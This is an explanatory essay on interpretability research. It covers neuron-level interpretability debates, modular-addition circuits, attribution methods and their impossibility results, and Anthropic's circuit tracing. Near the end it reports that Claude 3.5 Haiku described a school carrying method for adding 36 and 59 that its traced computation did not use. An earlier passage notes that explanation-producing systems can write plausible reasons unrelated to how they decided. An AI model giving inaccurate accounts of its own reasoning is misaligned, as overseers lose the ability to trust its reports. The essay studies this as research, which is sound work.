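Specialists were generally less enthusiastic about the essay than others were. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, who said that half his feed was OpenAI staff from outside the field celebrating and the other half was interpretability researchers calling the essay fine.

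Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was among the unconvinced. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still seem to have more than one meaning.

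This objection is hard to dismiss because people are good at finding something in common between any two things, and a researcher who keeps looking will usually find it. The "pr" neuron is convincing because "pr" is narrow and anyone can check it. Another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron for "a sense of righteousness" when a cheap purchase works out better than an expensive one, leaves much more room for interpretation.

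Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports two more criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because labelling a neuron is a much smaller task than explaining what the network does with it.

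### The technical paper and the first checks

On 10 November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published the technical companion he had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3, sends each token to a few selected experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of strong activations.

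They then grouped each neuron's activity by what drove it and what it affected. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
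- The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from the description. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could undo.
- The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests are demanding, and they partly answer the objection that the labels are only clever guesses. The first is less demanding, because random text is easy to tell from a passage about Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also use a more modest definition than the essay's title suggests. They ask whether a neuron has a few roles that someone can describe briefly, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

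People outside Goodfire soon published related results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for a question about the Gospels whose answer is John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description based on those inputs did not mention John.

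In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. That supports Cammarata, although a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different times would also pass this test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

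The result on sparsity has not held up as well across models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test on 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 percent. Tigges and colleagues had needed 7.8 percent, or 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons for every token, the share was 37.9 percent for the smallest model and 21.5 percent for the largest. Although the share fell with size, the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. If the pattern continues, an explanation of a single token will have to mention more neurons in a larger model, even if each is easy to read.

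Superposition may occur in only some parts of a network. In a language model, each layer's neurons read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results to it, so the stream has to carry information between all the layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share space in the stream but not in the neurons. Her main reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, like the false reading for B in the pentagon. She presents this as a belief and not a result. If she is right, Cammarata's neurons and the sharing that Elhage and colleagues described could exist in the same model, and researchers would need different tools for each.

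Being able to read individual neurons would not be enough to predict what a model will do. If Cammarata's sample is representative, GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by today's standards, has about 92,000 neurons without a single main meaning. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understood all of it. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects looks harmless but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

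## The two questions an explanation must answer

A label on a neuron describes what the neuron responds to, but not how the network uses that response. Gilpin and colleagues built their 2018 survey around a similar distinction between explanations of processing, which answer "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", and explanations of representation, which answer "What information does the network contain?"

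The survey likens explaining processing to explaining an ordinary program's execution trace, the record of the steps the program took in one run. It likens explaining representation to explaining the program's data structures, the forms in which it stores information. A programmer correcting a wrong invoice may need both. The trace might show that the program subtracted the third number in a customer's record twice, but she needs to know the data structure to see that the third number is a discount.

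### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by two standards. It is interpretable if people can understand it, so it has to be simple enough and use words that mean something to them. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

The two standards conflict in large networks. A full list of parameters is complete but unusable, as with Kimi K3, while a description short enough to use has to leave things out and so fails in some situations. Human raters tend to prefer simple descriptions, so a developer who relies on their ratings may end up with explanations that are persuasive but wrong. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people can't understand. They prefer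 methods that offer several levels of detail, and would judge a method on the whole range.

### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues answered both questions, at least in large part, for a small network that adds modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Adding modulo 113 means starting again at 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

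One way to get this answer is to add angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine. For a clock hand of length 1, the cosine is the height of the tip above the centre, and the sine is the tip's distance to the right.

| Hour | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
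|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the last row from the first two:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5, the first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine for two o'clock.

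### How the network adds modulo 113

The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in chatbots, with 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 parameters. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

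The network represents numbers as angles. Its first table of weights turns each number into cosines and sines, which place the number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn further round than the number before it. The network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, neighbouring numbers are about 45 degrees apart, so 0 and 8 almost coincide.

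As for processing, the network adds the angles. With w = 2πk/113, where 2π is a full turn, the number a has the angle wa. The neurons, together with a component called attention that brings information from different positions in the input together, produce cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The last weights then score each candidate answer, c, by another identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

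A cosine is highest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score peaks where c equals a + b modulo 113. For 9 + 5 on the clock face, the answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87, and the answer 8, directly opposite 2, scores −1.

With a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

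### Removing frequencies

Finding cosines in a network doesn't prove that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues altered or removed things inside it to see whether its output changed.

| Intervention | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Remove one of the five main frequencies from the scores | Significant rise |
| Remove one of the other frequencies | No harm |
| Remove everything except the five main frequencies | Fell by 70 percent |
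| Replace the activations of 433 neurons with trigonometric formulas | Rose by 3 percent |
| Remove the cosines and sines of the five frequencies from the neurons' output | Rose to 5.27 |

The loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with, so neither the 70 percent fall nor the 3 percent rise makes any practical difference. The increase in the last row does matter, because without those cosines and sines the network did worse than guessing. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

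These experiments also show a weakness in the survey's definition of completeness. People can predict nearly every output from "It adds modulo 113," so by that definition it is an almost complete explanation, even though it leaves out how the network works. But they would need something like the account in terms of circles to predict what happens when someone removes frequency 14. A complete explanation should therefore cover interventions too.

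### Clock or pizza

Researchers still disagree about how the network combines the two angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported that some networks used another method, which they called the "Pizza".

A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On the clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is two o'clock again. This suits a network that has few ways to multiply two inputs, because neurons that turn negatives into zero can double an angle fairly easily. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and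 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network's scores are therefore scaled by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With all its circles it got every sum right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another.

In the same experiments, only about 34 percent of the one-layer networks that had learned the task passed a test for circular representations, and the share among deeper networks was between 6 and 12 percent. The test was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but others had arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, which seems too strong given these figures.

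Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that the earlier accounts described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. For Pizza networks, they found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. The rectangles add up to approximately the area under the whole curve, which is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). They could then use the weights to prove a limit on the layer's error for all inputs, without trying each pair.

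Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, dispute that the methods are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe them all as versions of one scheme. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that is in every set. Similarly, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Clock and Pizza could still differ in detail under this scheme.

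Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59 and also examined models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they report that the supposed Clock networks averaged the two points, just as the Pizza networks did, and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If this also holds for modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues were wrong about how their network combines the angles. Their interventions would still show that the five frequencies carry the answer, and the scores peak at the same place under either method. But specialists were disputing the middle step of a one-layer network almost three years after its "full" explanation.

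The clock-face method is also a poor guide to how a large language model handles actual clocks and calendars. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, found that the model works out which month comes six months after August by ordinary base-10 addition, not on a circle of twelve. The study tested this partly by setting 28 neurons to zero or reversing their signs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) adds that the model uses the same 28 neurons, all in one layer, for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

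### Why neither answer supplies the other

Nanda and colleagues' network holds some information that it barely uses. Its first table of weights contains six frequencies of noticeable strength, but later parts of the network seem to make significant use of only five. A researcher who examined only that table could correctly report that the network places every number on a sixth circle, but wrongly assume that this circle affects the answers. Zhong and colleagues found a clearer case in a Pizza network with six circles. Using only three of them, the network got 99.7 percent of the sums right, but using only the other three, it got 16.7 percent. So finding information in a network, whether by examining its weights or by using probes to read its activations, doesn't show that the network uses it.

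We can also know which inputs mattered without knowing what they represented in the network. Changing either number always changes the right answer to a sum modulo 113, so an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, should report that both numbers matter. That would be true whether the network used a Clock, a Pizza or a memorised table of sums. For a loan application, such a method might show that the applicant's postcode lowered her score, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the model had treated the postcode as a sign of low income, ethnic origin or flood risk.

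Gilpin, Testart and colleagues acknowledge in *Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019) that methods that explain processing can't show why certain inputs were the most important, and that methods that explain representation can't show why a representation is relevant to the output.

In practice, though, people need at least part of the answer about representation before they can understand an answer about processing. For example, "It adds the angles" describes processing, but it makes sense only to someone who knows that the network represents numbers as angles. Nobody could follow a trace of every multiplication, even though it would answer the processing question completely without mentioning angles.

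### Whether there are other questions

Both questions are about a finished network, so neither covers how it developed. Nanda and colleagues could partly answer that for their network because they had saved versions of it during training. They removed the five main frequencies from each version and measured how much worse it performed. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the removal did little damage because the network was memorising sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the damage grew while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, so the network was building its circles before this could be seen in its answers. Then the memorised sums faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump never came without weight decay (a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters during training) or something similar.

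Nobody could learn this history from the final parameters. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to the random starting values, which are also missing from the finished network. For this task, people could build a network with no training history, like the one Søgaard imagined. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if a person picks the frequencies and draws each unit's starting angles at random, the network's chance of giving the right answer approaches certainty as the number of units grows. The network's history is therefore a further question, and training opacity concerns that question.

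People often want to know why a system gave one output and not another. The survey takes an example from research on automated planning, "Why DIDN'T you do B?" It is better to treat this as a more precise version of the processing question than as a separate one. Suppose someone asks why the modular-addition network chose the right answer over the one that is 8 too high. Frequency 14 is almost irrelevant, because the two answers score nearly the same on it, while frequency 35 accounts for much of the difference between their scores. For another wrong answer, other frequencies would matter more. The network follows the same procedure in each case, but the explanation must cover a different part of it.

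The same goes for how an output could have been different. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues give the example of a rejected borrower who would have received the loan if she had earned $1,000 more a month. They say explanations of processing can't answer this kind of question. A picture that only highlights the important inputs can't, but someone who knew the whole procedure could work out the answer. Anyone able to run the model could also find it using the Rotterdam journalists' method.

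The survey separates "why" questions from "why-should" questions, which are about whether an output is justified. A description of a network's insides cannot settle a why-should question alone, because wrong answers have mechanisms behind them too. The rules of arithmetic make 2 the right answer to 9 + 5 on a clock, but a network that answered 3 would also have a mechanism for producing its answer. Checking the output is not enough either. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues mention a breast-cancer classifier that was very accurate because it had learned to recognise the resolution of the scanner, which no doctor would accept as a reason for a diagnosis. To judge whether a decision is justified, people need to know what the system relied on, and they need a standard from medicine, law or ethics for what it should rely on.

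The survey's third category is explanation-producing systems, which developers design to be easier to explain. Some have an attention component that shows which parts of the input they are weighting. Others learn representations in which each number is supposed to stand for one meaningful property. Still others are trained on large collections of explanations written by people, and write a sentence beginning with "because" after they make a decision.

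This category covers ways of answering the same two questions, but it adds a new difficulty. If such a system gives an absurd reason, the reason alone doesn't show whether the decision or the explanation is at fault. A sensible reason can also mislead, because a system can learn to write what a person would have written while deciding on some other basis. Gilpin and colleagues suggest comparing these explanations with what users expect, but that tests only whether they sound right. Checking whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the system actually did, requires answering the processing question by other means.

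## Why a given input yields a given output

An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. A bank gives a rejected applicant an attribution when it tells her that her income counted against her and her address did not. Attributions are easy to read, and programmers can compute them for almost any model. But "contributed" can mean several things, and two standard methods can give different scores for the same input to the same network.

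### Scoring the two switches

The simplest method uses the gradient. For a network f with inputs x1 to xn, the score of input i is

∂f/∂xi

This is the slope of the output as xi changes while the other inputs stay the same. Training also uses slopes, but of the loss as the parameters change.

When both switches in the two-switch network are on, both units are active, and the output is (x1 + x2) − 2 × (x1 + x2 − 1). This simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2, so the gradient gives each switch a score of −1.

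The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it to a network, an analyst first chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting. Here the baseline is both switches off. She then changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, notes how much the output changes at each step, and repeats this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes:

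φi = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two switches allow only two orders.

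| Order | Change from switch 1 | Change from switch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1, then switch 2 | 0 to 1: +1 | 1 to 0: −1 |
| Switch 2, then switch 1 | 1 to 0: −1 | 0 to 1: +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

The gradient gives −1 and the Shapley value gives 0 because they measure different things. The gradient measures how the output responds to small changes from the switches' current settings. In this network, it also correctly predicts that turning one switch off will raise the output from 0 to 1. When both are turned off, the two gradient scores together predict a rise to 2, but the output stays at 0.

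Shapley values divide up the difference between the current output and the baseline output. The output is 0 with both switches on and 0 with both off, so the difference is 0 and each switch gets a value of 0. But flipping either switch changes the output, so a value of 0 doesn't mean that a switch doesn't matter.

The result depends on the baseline as much as on the method, even when the analyst makes no mistakes. If she uses switch 1 on and switch 2 off as the baseline, switch 1 gets 0 and switch 2 gets −1. If she averages the results over all four possible inputs as baselines, both switches get −0.25.

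Shapley values also can't show which procedure a network uses. They depend only on the four outputs, so the other network from the opening example, with its two one-sided detectors, gets the same scores. The gradient differs between the two networks, but only because they behave differently when a switch is slightly past "on", a position no real switch has.

Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the slope for each input along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each average by the change in that input. When both inputs go from off to on, each slope is +1 for the first half of the line and −1 for the second, so the average is 0, which matches the Shapley value.

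Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of inputs grows. A neural network with 315 inputs, as many as Rotterdam's welfare model used, has 2^315 (more than 10^94) combinations of baseline and actual values. People therefore use approximations such as SHAP, introduced in 2017.

### Scrambling the network

For an image classifier, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture in which the brightness of each pixel shows its score. By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways of making these maps and often judged a method by whether the bright pixels looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

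In one test of saliency maps, researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned remained. After each step, they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. A map that describes what the network has learned should change a great deal.

Maps from the plain gradient changed when the researchers scrambled the network, and so did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, was popular for the crisp outlines in its maps. It failed the test because its maps stayed practically the same no matter how much of the network was scrambled. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds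 outlines without any training. A developer who used such a map to debug a network would have learned mostly about the photograph rather than the network.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the digit's shape was no longer related to its label. If a map of a medical scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't explain how the scan related to the diagnosis.

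Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the scrambling, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the scores, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original ones. Much of the bird's shape comes from the formula, which multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores 0, whatever the network has learned.

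The tests also have problems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that their results depend on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. The paper also notes that the correct map is generally unknown.

Passing the scrambling test is only a minimum requirement. A program that printed the network's weights in a jumbled order would pass without explaining anything. Some researchers still draw stronger conclusions from the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats it on a new kind of image classifier, finds that scrambling changes the maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

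### Different models with the same score

Replacing failing methods with SHAP or integrated gradients, which appealed to many people because they obey mathematical rules, may not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of these rules make the scores unreliable for some of the questions people most want to answer.

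Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the current output and the average baseline output:

Σ φj = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Completeness causes trouble even in a model with only one input. Suppose two lenders score applicants by how many credit cards they have, and the baseline is no cards. Lender A adds 0.1 for every card. Lender B adds 0.2 for each of the first three cards and subtracts 0.2 for each one after that.

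| Cards | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Completeness requires the attribution score to be 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 in both cases, so it can't show that a fifth card would help the applicant with lender A and hurt her with lender B. Linearity makes it possible to build the same kind of example in a model with many inputs.

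The general theorem needs two further assumptions. The baseline must include values some distance from the applicant's own, as it does when people use the training data or a black image. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks of a reasonable size easily are. Then, for any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart near a given input, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that get the same score.

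A user who relies only on SHAP scores therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing. Suppose an auditor wants to catch models that react to a watermark on an X-ray, and she has a rule based on SHAP scores that flags all of them. Some model that doesn't react to the watermark has the same score as one that does, so her rule flags it too. If she instead flagged models with that score only some of the time, at random, she would have fewer false alarms, but the rate of correct detections she can guarantee would also fall.

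Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' measured survival. The example of the two switches shows why that inference can fail.

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the methods do better on networks trained on real data. For each of eight standard datasets, they trained ten networks, computed scores for 20 examples, and varied the inputs to find the right answers. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at finding inputs the network was sensitive to. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data. On images, no method did much better than chance, but that test was rather harsh because each input was a single pixel,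 and people usually care about larger regions.

The theorem doesn't rule out explaining outputs by their inputs. Most attribution methods work for linear models. The gradient measures slope, so it is reliable for small enough changes. An applicant who wants to know whether a fifth card would help can ask the lender to run the model again with five cards. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated querying, and the journalists who investigated Rotterdam's model did much the same. It takes many more runs than a single score would, and the user has to decide in advance what to ask.

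### Scores that change when the model is retrained

Another difficulty arises when inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose applicants' incomes and rents rise and fall together. A lender trains a model that relies mainly on income, then retrains it with different random starting weights and gets an equally accurate model that relies mainly on rent. A faithful ranking of the inputs by importance has to put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of the models.

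*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs overlap in this way. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, not that its scores add up. A ranking that declared income and rent tied could presumably be faithful and stable, but it would not be complete. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it.

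If an applicant wants to know why one particular model rejected her, the instability is not a fault, because the two models do work differently. It becomes a problem when a bank retrains its model every few months and gives customers or regulators a single ranking as if it described lending in general. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing the instability to them.

Given these results, attribution scores are best used to suggest which inputs to vary. An analyst with 315 inputs can't try every combination, but she can use the ranking to choose where to start. If the law requires an explanation of what would have changed a decision, as the CJEU's ruling on credit checks allows, she should base it on running the model again with changed inputs rather than on the ranking.

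### Building a substitute that people can trace

An attribution can include only parts of the input. The explanation people want often includes a step that is not in the input, such as a diagnosis the model inferred from a list of symptoms before giving advice. To find such steps, researchers have to trace the calculation through the network.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for explaining why a model produces a given output from a given input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token.

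1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a great many features, of which only a few are active at a time. It learns to produce the same results as each layer of neurons. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.
2. They run the prompt through the original model and record where its attention goes, meaning which earlier tokens it draws information from. They also record how far the substitute's results are off in each layer. They build both into the substitute, which then gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
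3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the recorded errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is the activation of the first multiplied by the weight that connects them. To take invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the arrow has a strength of 2.
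4. They remove the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph accounts for. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group similar features by hand and give each group a label.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of the features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

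The corrections guarantee the exact match in step 2, so that match is not evidence that the substitute works like the model. A better measure is how often the two agree without corrections. In a small research model with 18 layers, the best substitute agreed with the original on the next token in half of the test cases. The test excluded words that were very easy for the model to predict, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But a substitute that is wrong this often cannot fully explain the original, and only step 5 tests the model itself.

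### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin". The graph also contained a weaker shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

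The researchers then intervened in the original model, having chosen the labels and groups beforehand.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
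| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered with California's capital. This is the most convincing of these tests, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to California. If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state features should not have changed it to Sacramento.

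The same method found a hidden step in a medical example. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and abnormal liver results, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, which the prompt never named and which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. An attribution could have shown that the pregnancy and the blood pressure mattered most, but it could not have revealed the role of preeclampsia.

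These interventions are fairly crude. To suppress a feature, the researchers pushed it past zero to the opposite of its normal value or beyond, which never happens when the model runs normally. They usually changed whole groups of features, tried different ranges of layers, and kept the range with the largest effect. They also held the model's attention fixed. So the interventions show that the Texas features can determine the answer, but are weaker evidence of how much those features contribute when nobody interferes.

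In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graphs and the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the substitute responded much as the original did, but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

### What the graphs leave out

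Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explanations cover only a small part of what the model does.

The biggest gap in the 2025 method was attention. The researchers copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, so the graph couldn't explain why it drew on those tokens. For example, they asked the model to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It chose B, and the graph attributed this to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". The model must somehow have connected 1945 with the end of the war and passed over the other two years, but this happened in the computation of the attention patterns, which the graph left out. The researchers could explain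 part of that computation, but only through further work by hand.

Errors in the substitute model caused a different kind of failure. A user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, and the original model refused it. The substitute's training data contained little such text, so it reproduced the original's calculations badly. Nearly all the nodes above the disguised words represented errors, and the researchers could not trace how the original model had recognised the request.

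The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. The model has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question, and these seem to be active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a familiar name suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When the question is about an invented person, Michael Batkin, they stay active and the model declines to guess. The suppressed features are part of the explanation for the Jordan answer but are missing from its graph, and the researchers found them by comparing the two prompts.

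In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) filled some of these gaps by adding explanations of attention to the graphs. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* lets anyone build such graphs for models that have a suitable substitute and test them by intervention. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

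Work on neurons in 2026 may allow a more basic improvement. Researchers who build the graph from the model's own neurons need no substitute, so they would avoid its errors and the worry that it reaches the same results by a different route. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found that their features worked clearly better for this purpose than neurons, but a later result from Arora and colleagues suggests otherwise. If that result holds for the largest models, the remaining obstacles would be attention and the size of the graphs.

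### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model can also produce a written explanation of its answer, which takes much less work than tracing its computation. Researchers compared such an explanation with the traced computation for one addition problem.

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer to two parallel calculations. One approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

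When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the graph contained no such procedure.

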